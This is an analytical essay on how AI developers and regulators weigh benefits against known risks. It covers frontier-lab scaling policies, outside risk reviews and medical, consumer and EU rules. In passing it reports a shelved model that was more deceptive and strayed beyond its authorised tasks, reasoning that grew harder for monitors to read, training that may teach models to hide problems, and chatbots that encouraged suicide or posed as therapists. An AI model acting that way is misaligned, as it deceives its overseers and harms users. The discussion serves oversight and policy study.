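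Applied to the invented app, with the deaths divided by age as above, its main requirements would give these results:

| The commission's requirement | Result for the app |
|---|---|
| Reduce risks to those necessary for the purpose | The original design fails if the safer one is available |
| Demand an especially strong justification for a significant risk of serious harm, usually a likely benefit to the same people | Adults might pass if the 15 averted deaths are real, but minors fail |
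| Show that it is appropriate to involve vulnerable people | Lonely adults could pass, since the app is meant for them, but only with evidence about people like them |
| Prefer adults to children when choosing whom to expose | The app fails, because it took both from the start |
| Give people the relevant risks and benefits when asking for consent | The app passes only if users learn about the flaw in words they understand |

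The commission had seen the harm that results when nobody asks who bears the risk. In the Tuskegee study, researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis to keep observing the disease. In the 19th century, poor patients on hospital wards were research subjects, while private patients got most of the improved care. An app could repeat this pattern on a smaller scale if free users were exposed to its flaws first and paying users got the repaired version.

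The commission also worried about protecting people too much. It saw that prisoners might feel pressure to volunteer for research, but that barring them from it would deny them a choice open to everyone else. A rule that kept every depressed adult away from companion bots would raise the same difficulty.

The Belmont Report was never meant for consumer products, and a company could fairly object to applying it to them. The commission distinguished research, which aims to produce general knowledge, from treatment meant to help a particular patient, and expressly left social experiments undecided. Research subjects often take risks for other people's sake, whereas app users expect to benefit from the app themselves. But if users bear the risk for their own good, the company needs evidence that people like them do benefit. When a company says it must release a flawed product to learn how to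 improve it, its users are partly research subjects.

### Revenue is not an extra benefit

The commission defined a benefit as something of positive value to health or welfare, which excludes a company's income. Broader cost-benefit analysis can include profits, but they are easy to miscount. Suppose 50,000 of the app's users pay $100 a year, and the service is worth $140 to each of them. The company receives $5 million and spends $3 million running the app.

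Subscribers pay $5 million for a service that is worth $7 million to them and costs the company $3 million to provide. Before counting any harm, the gain is $4 million, of which subscribers keep $2 million and the company keeps $2 million as profit. If the company added its revenue to the $7 million and claimed $12 million in benefits, it would be counting the subscription fees twice. HM Treasury makes a similar point about grants and taxes, which cost the payer exactly what they bring the recipient. It also tells officials to leave out money already spent, so the cost of developing the app is no reason to keep it running.

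The company could reply that revenue is evidence of value, and it often is, since people seldom keep paying for something useless. But it is weaker evidence when the known flaw is that the bot makes people dependent, because dependent users may keep paying for a product they enjoy less and less. If revenue also funds better safeguards, the company can count the deaths those safeguards prevent once it has measured them.

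## How frontier labs justify releasing models with known risks

Frontier labs also defend their models by pointing to the benefits, but the potential harms and benefits are larger. The possible harms include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or escaping its developer's control. The benefits include faster medical research, better defences against hackers and a safer AI industry. The worst of these harms have never happened and many of the benefits are still in the future, so nobody can measure either with a survey or a trial.

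### When the harm is a possible catastrophe

Suppose a new model would save 1,000 lives by speeding up medical research but might help cause a disaster that would kill ten million people. Releasing it saves lives on average only if it raises the chance of the disaster by less than 1 in 10,000. Two experts could disagree about whether it does, and no existing test could show which of them is right. One who puts the increase at 1 in 100,000 would expect 100 deaths and release the model, while one who puts it at 1 in 1,000 would expect 10,000 deaths and hold it back.

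A clean record doesn't help much either. If a lab has released ten models without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 26%, by the formula used earlier for clean test conversations. The true risk may be far lower, but ten releases are too few to show that.

So the labs have to rely on judgement. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an estimate that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, made in August 2026. Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to design an unprecedentedly dangerous biological weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. The overall estimates it cites run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low. How much any one model adds to the danger is also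 a guess.

Mistakes are also harder to undo. RotaShield's manufacturer could withdraw its vaccine within a year, but nobody can reverse a pandemic or recall a stolen copy of a model. The victims would also include people who never used the model and gained nothing from it. These are good reasons to limit the risk in advance, as labs tried to do in their first safety policies.

### How Anthropic moved from fixed limits to weighing

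Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that approach. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". It named capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, such as giving someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help with biological weapons. It would treat a model as having crossed such a threshold unless it could show otherwise. If it then couldn't supply the safeguards or an adequate substitute, it would withdraw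 the model or pause the training of equally capable ones. Anthropic weighed benefits when it set these standards, but the policy made no exception for useful models that failed them.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add only a little to the risk. If it lowered them, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

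Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made that exception the reasoning behind the whole policy. The company described a collective action problem, in which no developer can make the world safe alone. If a careful lab pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following unilaterally. It acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

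The reasoning is unchanged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Safeguards meant to bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level | Anthropic's own plans, plus stricter industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't promise to meet alone |
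| If safeguards fall short | Substitute measures, then withdrawal or a pause in training | A required delay in two situations that depend on competitors, and otherwise a decision for Anthropic |
| Benefits | Considered when setting the standards | Each Risk Report explains whether they justify the risks |
| Competitors | A footnote allows weaker safeguards if a rival lacks them | Central to the policy |

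The argument for the change is serious, because limiting the risk from one company doesn't limit the total risk to the world. But the new policy mostly gives outsiders an explanation in place of a rule they could hold Anthropic to.

### What Anthropic must explain, and who has to approve it

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify that risk. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. This promise is valuable because a lab that discusses only marginal risk can leave a very large total risk unmentioned.

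The policy asks for more if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and goes ahead partly on marginal-risk grounds. It then has to:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its decision
- set out the benefits of continuing
- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission, only after approving the report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve it.

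These checks are sensible, but Anthropic's own judgements determine whether they apply. If it considers the industry-wide risk moderate rather than high, it doesn't have to give the extra explanation. The explanation is required when a report relies "partly" on competitors' behaviour, but the vote is required only when that argument is "major", so a report could use the argument without needing approval from the board or the Trust. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past a certain threshold for automating AI research and also omits information readers need. The Trust can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't do so for the August report.

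An appendix commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past that research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic must wait until it can match them. (It also promises to try to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at reasonable cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.)

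The dangerous case lies between these two. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic and a competitor are closely matched and the competitor can't show that its model is safe. Neither applies if the evidence about competitors is unclear, which Anthropic expects to happen often. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but that leaves the choice to its executives when competition gives them the strongest reason to continue.

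### How the Risk Reports count benefits

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. The discussion of benefits fills about four of its more than 100 pages. Anthropic rightly asked what it adds beyond what the industry would do anyway. It named three kinds of benefit: directing AI towards especially useful work, making safety practices cheap enough for other labs to copy, and informing governments and the public. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, published safety methods, and support for a Californian AI safety law.

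These are mostly activities rather than results. A discount means that a charity paid less, but it doesn't show what the charity achieved, and the 10,000 scientists might have done just as well with a rival's model. The safety methods are the most promising example, because if other labs adopt them they reduce risks that Anthropic doesn't control. To use the methods as evidence, Anthropic would have to show who adopted them, what difference they made, and whether someone else would soon have developed them.

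Anthropic concluded that the risks were low and that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the work kept the company in a position to carry out "potentially beneficial activities". Much of the claimed benefit is a chance to do good later. That chance has value, but how much depends on how the company behaves when doing good requires sacrifice. Anthropic acknowledged that its position wasn't worth preserving no matter what, and that the benefits section would matter more if the risks rose.

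It also said it may be helping less careful developers catch up by showing that powerful models make money and by giving competitors something to learn from. This drawback is hard to weigh against the benefits. It said the effect might raise or lower the overall risk, and called it a meaningful caveat to its conclusions.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, the benefits listed in the August report include the limited early release of a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic's refusal of certain surveillance and weapons uses, its support for legislation, and its strong safeguards. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company again concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, though it said this could change. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of the claimed benefits but thinks the company "cannot be objective" about the conclusion. If Anthropic has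 already used the safeguards to lower its estimate of the harm, it can't count them again as a benefit unless other labs copy them.

Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report provides better evidence. People defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take up to a day. Neither figure measures harm prevented, since a flaw is dangerous until somebody fixes it and a faster report saves lives only if somebody acts on it sooner. But the company could build on the first figure by counting how many flaws defenders fixed before anyone exploited them, and how many of those an older or rival model would have missed.

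### What outside reviewers found

A short case for the benefits may be enough when the risk really is low, so the risk estimate matters a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the part of the February report on AI models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low, and that this conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

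In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. The company also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, a stronger model it was keeping for internal use, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

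The same report disclosed a serious mistake. Filters against help with biological weapons had been off for about 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Few companies would publish such a mistake. Anthropic revised its February verdict for the worse, though it still considered the risk low. But when it concluded in February that the benefits justified the risks, it was relying on some protections that weren't working.

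METR then reviewed the August report with access to extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-assisted research, and that the report understated how much AI was speeding up that research. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

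The threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the August report's cut-off date. Under the new wording, the company doesn't count the threshold as crossed if AI assistance is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. The new definition may well describe the danger better, but it's harder to trust a company's limits when it rewrites them as it approaches them.

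On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic deserves credit for not waiting until the evidence was beyond dispute.

An outside review's independence depends on its terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of the misalignment section in its August report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions. Even so, the public has reason to give a favorable review less than full weight when the lab could have blocked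 an unfavorable one.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, Axios reported. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with added safeguards and a Critical rating for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. In the April 2025 version of that framework, OpenAI said this level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also said it would halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

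The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute tested them with their safeguards off, against a network with no active defenders, and a set-up error gave them extra access. The result is good evidence that the models can cause serious harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm they can do with the safeguards on.

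OpenAI argued that people who defend computer systems would benefit from the model. This is reasonable, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, and attackers will probably get similar tools soon. But the argument supports releasing the model to defenders, not to everyone. Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos Preview in this way, giving it to selected organisations for defensive work before any wider release.

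A head start for defenders has drawbacks too, because the chosen organisations are unlikely to include small hospitals or volunteers who maintain free software, and both need protection. To justify a general release, OpenAI would have to show that the release protects more systems than a longer head start would. Useful evidence would include how many serious flaws defenders fixed before the release and how many attacks the model has helped with since.

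OpenAI also disclosed that the model had become harder to monitor by reading its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a person or another program a chance to spot trouble. If a monitor that used to catch 95% of harmful attempts now catches 80%, four times as many get through, even if the model makes no more attempts. Any estimate of residual risk therefore has to account for how well the safeguards work on this model.

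### Why "better than the last model" isn't a justification

Labs often point out that a new model behaves better than its predecessor. Suppose the old model did something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and carried out a million tasks a month, causing 100 incidents. The new one does harm at half that rate, but it is so useful that people give it ten million tasks a month, so it causes 500 incidents. Each incident may also be worse if people trust the new model with more valuable systems. Even if the total harm had fallen, we couldn't tell from the comparison whether the model does any good.

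Whether a new model looks safer also depends on which predecessor it is compared with. Developers try to stop the scoring system used in training from seeing a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide problems. Anthropic found that it had repeatedly failed to keep the reasoning hidden. It estimated that the failures affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, figures that Mowshowitz reads as lower bounds. By this measure, Mythos 5 improved on Mythos Preview, but its figure is more than 13 times that of Opus 4.6.

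OpenAI showed that a lab can apply a stricter test when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later in September. It had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

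GPT-6.1 Astra would presumably have been useful to defenders and scientists as well, but OpenAI didn't accept that as an excuse for the failure. The decision was easier because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and would miss only the improvement. The benefits of most frontier releases should likewise be measured against the models people already have, since hardly anyone would be left without AI if they couldn't use the newest one.

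### What other labs' policies allow

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind's promise to balance safety with innovation allows benefits to offset risks but doesn't specify how much. In its 2025 framework, the company also presented some measures as recommendations for the industry, because they would protect society much less if other labs didn't adopt them.

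Meta assesses a model's benefits alongside its risks, and it built marginal risk into its definitions. Under its February 2025 framework, it considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A dangerous ability matters less under that test once another company's model has it, so the first lab to release such a model makes it easier for other labs to release theirs.

xAI took a different approach in August 2025, setting numerical limits such as a requirement that its model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Outsiders can check a limit like this without having to estimate benefits. But it is a limit on behaviour in tests, and a model that refuses 96% of dangerous requests could still do great harm with the other 4%.

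### Whether a careful lab has to stay at the frontier

Anthropic's case relies on the world being safer with the company at the frontier than without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that developers and governments can change the risk of disaster from AI, so it matters a great deal who builds AI and how. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed.

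He is surely right that the risk isn't fixed, but a careful lab could raise it or lower it. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if the lab withdraws, and 8% if it stays and others copy its safety methods. If its success also makes rivals move faster, and that adds 3 percentage points, the total is 11%, which is worse than if the lab had withdrawn. Nobody can measure these numbers yet. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's lead is already making competitors, particularly OpenAI, push harder.

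The argument that others would do it anyway is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A terrorist needs only one poorly protected model, so if a rival already offers one, a second adds little risk. But each lab separately risks losing control of its own model. If five labs each have an independent 2% chance of this, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. With four labs it would be 7.8%, so each lab adds about 1.8 percentage points, nearly its full 2%. A lab that appeals to marginal risk should say which kind of danger it means.

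Several labs can argue at once that they are more careful than whoever would take their place, and more than one of them could be right. But at most one can be more careful than all the others. In the example, all five labs could stay because each believed it was the responsible one, and together they would still run a risk of nearly 10% that none of them would choose alone.

Defenders reply that a lab that leaves doesn't remove its share of the risk, because its staff, investors and customers may move to less careful companies. They also argue that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers, and that governments are more likely to listen to a company that builds such models. In its February report, Anthropic added that slowing down could cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. It also says the best solution would be for outside bodies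 to judge the safety of every frontier developer, which would make the argument unnecessary. The defenders' arguments are good reasons to keep doing research at the frontier, but weaker reasons to sell every model that results.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reject the whole approach. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI developers have used a supposed arms race to replace established safety limits with looser ones, and have taken over decisions that belong to democratic processes about how much danger to human life is acceptable. More recently, over 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the severe risks of Anthropic's work. They published it the day before the company went public, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, a newsletter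 from the group that led the statement. The signatures show that the concern is widespread among eminent scientists, but not whether the world would be safer without Anthropic.

A lab that believes its own argument should say in advance what would change its mind. It would count against the argument if:

- rivals rarely adopted the lab's safety practices
- rivals sped up after each of its releases
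- the lab loosened its limits whenever they became inconvenient
- the lab could pause without losing its influence

There is already some evidence against the claim that a careful lab can't stop even briefly without falling behind. In 2026 OpenAI paused training runs for two weeks after a security failure, and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it remained one of the leading labs. These delays were short, and a year-long pause might turn out very differently.

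In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. We don't know how many employees held these views, but they have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, and many of them would lose money if their employer slowed down.

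Six days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic did this even though its policy doesn't require a pause when competitors are close behind.

However, a lab can pause a model's release and keep developing it. In August Anthropic was already using Model 2 heavily for its own coding and research. Holding a model back protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does much less to reduce the risk that the model sabotages research or escapes control. Patients, scientists and defenders outside the company also can't use an unreleased model directly, so the lab has to justify the remaining risk by what the model contributes to its own research.

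## What evidence should be required, and who should judge it

In most of the cases so far, the company has judged its own benefit claim. Older industries seldom leave that decision to the seller alone. Their rules differ on who bears the burden of proof (the duty to produce the evidence), what evidence counts, who decides, and when the decision must be reviewed. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it is for most AI products, because the side that bears it then loses.

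### Medical devices

Medical device makers in many countries follow ISO 14971, a risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The manufacturer writes down how much risk is acceptable, then reduces any risk above that level. It has to try a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. If a risk is still too high and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer may consider whether the device's benefits outweigh it.

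If a companion-bot company followed this standard and received reports of its bot encouraging suicide, it would have to improve the bot and add filters or human reviewers before it could cite benefits such as satisfied users. The standard's weakness is that manufacturers write their own criteria, so a lenient manufacturer can follow every step and still accept too much risk.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acts as a second judge for medical devices. Makers of high-risk devices have to show that the probable benefit to health outweighs the probable risk, and the same weighing applies to many new kinds of device. According to FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), reviewers consider how large the benefit is, how likely a patient is to get it, how long it lasts, and what other treatments exist.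 They generally don't count theoretical benefits.

A device maker may submit any evidence it likes, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence", which can include well-documented case histories by qualified experts as well as randomised trials. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions generally can't show that a device is safe or effective, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is in question. If the same rule applied to AI companies, they couldn't establish a benefit with a few grateful testimonials, but a few alarming transcripts could start an investigation. This difference is reasonable, even if it may look unfair to companies, because an investigation can clear a product, while an unfounded approval puts everyone who uses the product at risk.

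The standard allows some risk. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, every patient in a trial has a device surgically implanted after all other treatments have failed, but the researchers switch on only half of the devices. The device has a 75% chance of substantially helping the patient, the surgery has a 1% chance of killing the patient, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts beyond a year. The agency says it would probably approve the device. It also says that a verdict can become outdated, for instance when a better treatment arrives.

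The makers of many devices take an easier route and show only that their product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. This has the same drawback as comparing an AI model with its predecessor, because the older product may never have undergone a demanding test.

### What the FDA has decided about generative AI

According to MedTech Dive, by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. So no company can yet say that the agency has weighed the benefits and risks of its therapy chatbot and approved it.

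In November 2025, an FDA official told the agency's advisers that it normally expects double-blind randomised trials for digital mental-health treatments that don't use AI, Law360 reported. In such a trial, neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them know who got the real treatment. That is hard to arrange with a chatbot, and the FDA asked for ideas. The advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for patients with major depression who didn't want ordinary therapy. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, they were reluctant to recommend it for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide, without a clinician's oversight.

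In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that raised the idea of testing AI devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). A product would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. It might then be tested with actors playing patients, or run silently alongside real care while clinicians checked its answers. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that the FDA would judge risk by how independently the product acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. In the discussion paper, the FDA also considers accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

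None of this is policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Patients, health-care providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### How a label avoids the health standard

Most chatbots that people use for their mental health never reach the FDA. The agency's authority depends largely on what the maker intends the product for, and the maker shows its intention mainly through what it claims. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January, lists examples of where the line falls:

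| Claim | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| The product helps users relax or manage stress | A wellness claim, which escapes device review if the product is low-risk |
| The product tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help in living well with anxiety | Also a wellness claim, as part of a healthy lifestyle |
| The product helps treat an anxiety disorder | A medical claim, outside the wellness policy |

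Two companies could therefore sell almost the same chatbot, and only the one that promised to treat an illness would need to prove anything to the FDA. The FDA warns that a product covered by its wellness policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

The policy has limits. Whether a product qualifies depends on its functions as well as its advertising, so software that guides treatment doesn't qualify just because it is marketed as a coach. The policy also excludes products that could endanger people without specific controls. A bot that has been documented repeatedly encouraging suicide arguably belongs in that group, but the examples in the guidance are lasers, sunlamps and implants. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI products and leaves developers unsure how it applies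 to them.

Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) says many developers choose words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid medical device rules. The research institute argues that a chatbot that delivers structured therapy should count as a medical device whatever its maker calls it.

A "general purpose" label works similarly. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment, even though people use it for therapy. A researcher told the FDA's advisers that nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study said they had used a model for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots had falsely claimed to be therapists. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots remain outside the agency's purview.

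A company can reasonably decide to sell comfort instead of treatment, but it shouldn't then defend a flaw by saying that the product prevents suicide. If it claims a medical benefit, it should accept the medical standard of evidence. If it offers only comfort, that is the only benefit that should be weighed against the harm.

### Advertising claims and unfair practices

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, even when the product is labelled as wellness. For health benefits, its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022) generally expects randomised trials in people, and the research has to match the product and the claim. A company that advertised its current bot with a survey of the 2021 version would struggle to meet either requirement.

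In 2016 Lumos Labs, the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that it lacked adequate evidence for its claims that the games improved performance at work and school and delayed mental decline. The FTC can bring such charges even when the product isn't a medical device. But the rule requiring companies to have evidence for their claims covers only marketing, so a company can leave a harmful flaw in its product as long as it advertises nothing it can't prove.

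The FTC can also act against unfair practices. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC has to prove its case, so missing evidence helps the company, which is almost the reverse of the FDA's approach.

The Commission's 1984 decision on the tractor maker International Harvester shows how to count the benefits. The company had known for years that hot fuel could spurt from some of its tractors when a driver loosened the fuel cap. Several people were seriously burned and at least one died. The Commission compared these injuries with the modest cost of warning farmers properly, rather than with the usefulness of tractors. A chatbot company accused of ignoring a cheap safeguard should expect the same comparison.

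### Whether European law lets benefits offset risks

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that marks exams or decides who gets public benefits. Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Like ISO 14971, it puts design first, but it has no later step in which the provider can use benefits to justify a risk that is still unacceptable. It also doesn't define "acceptable", so a provider could take benefits into account when judging the remaining risk without saying so.

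Benefits do appear elsewhere in the Act. Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider them before adding a use to the high-risk list. Article 46 lets national authorities allow a system onto the market before its conformity check is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. In both cases a public authority weighs the benefit, and permission under Article 46 is temporary.

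For most of the listed high-risk uses, though, providers carry out the conformity check themselves. An amending law has postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Most companion bots fall outside the high-risk list, but the Act still requires them to make clear that users are talking to an AI. It also bans manipulating people, or exploiting their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm.

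The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable ones. Developers who sign that chapter define measurable tiers of risk in advance and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they have to add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it. The code doesn't list a model's benefits as a substitute for these steps, but developers set the tiers themselves. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

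### Companion-bot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, takes a simpler approach, with requirements that apply no matter how much good a companion bot does. An operator may not let the bot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring people in danger to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the bot isn't human, and take reasonable steps to keep the bot from producing sexually explicit images.

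It also defines a companion bot mainly by whether it can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. A company therefore can't avoid this definition just by calling its companion an entertainment product.

It requires little evidence, however. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, along with their protocols. A higher number could mean that more users were in distress or that the software got better at detecting it, and the number doesn't show whether anyone got help. No agency has to approve a bot before release. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

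| Standard | Who has to prove what | What evidence counts | Who decides | When the decision reopens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | The maker has to reduce risk before citing benefits | Tests, data and published research | The maker, often with a regulator checking | When experience in use reveals new risks |
| FDA review of high-risk devices | The maker has to show that benefits outweigh risks | Valid scientific evidence | The FDA | After new data or major changes |
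| FTC rule on health advertising | The company needs proof before it advertises | Usually randomised trials | The FTC and the courts | When the FTC challenges a claim |
| FTC unfairness test | The FTC has to show unjustified injury | Evidence of injury, avoidability and benefits | The FTC and the courts | When the FTC brings a case |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The provider has to show that it meets the rules | Technical files and tests against preset measures | Often the provider, with authorities able to step in | After serious incidents or substantial changes |
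| EU code for general-purpose models | The developer has to justify accepting the risk | Model evaluations, some by outsiders | The developer, overseen by the EU's AI Office | As models and risks change |
| California's SB 243 | The operator has to maintain a protocol, and an injured user has to prove a violation | Published protocols and referral counts | The courts | When someone sues |

The FDA's standard is the only one in the table that requires a company to prove a benefit to an outside judge before selling the product. No generative chatbot has met it yet.

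### Matching the evidence to the product's role

One sensible proposal is to require more evidence as a product takes on a more serious role. The FDA's idea of judging a device by its independence and the consequences of its errors would do this for medicine. NICE, England's health-guidance body, already groups digital health tools by what they do and expects stronger evidence for those that treat or diagnose.

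A product's role should include what people actually use it for. If a company knows that thousands of users treat its "study helper" as a therapist, it should have to study those users. Otherwise, requiring more evidence for ambitious claims will mostly encourage companies to make vague ones.

Some evidence also has to cover months of use. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind and breaks no rule, so a test that grades one reply at a time would pass them all. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts and makes the others harder to consider.

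The example is hypothetical, and Li and colleagues say that long use isn't harmful in itself. They argue that a sample of acceptable replies doesn't show that sustained use is safe. To find out whether it is, researchers could recruit new users and similar non-users, then measure loneliness and time with other people in both groups every month for a year. They would have to name the harmful outcome in advance and try to find participants who dropped out.

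### Certifying benefits as well as safety

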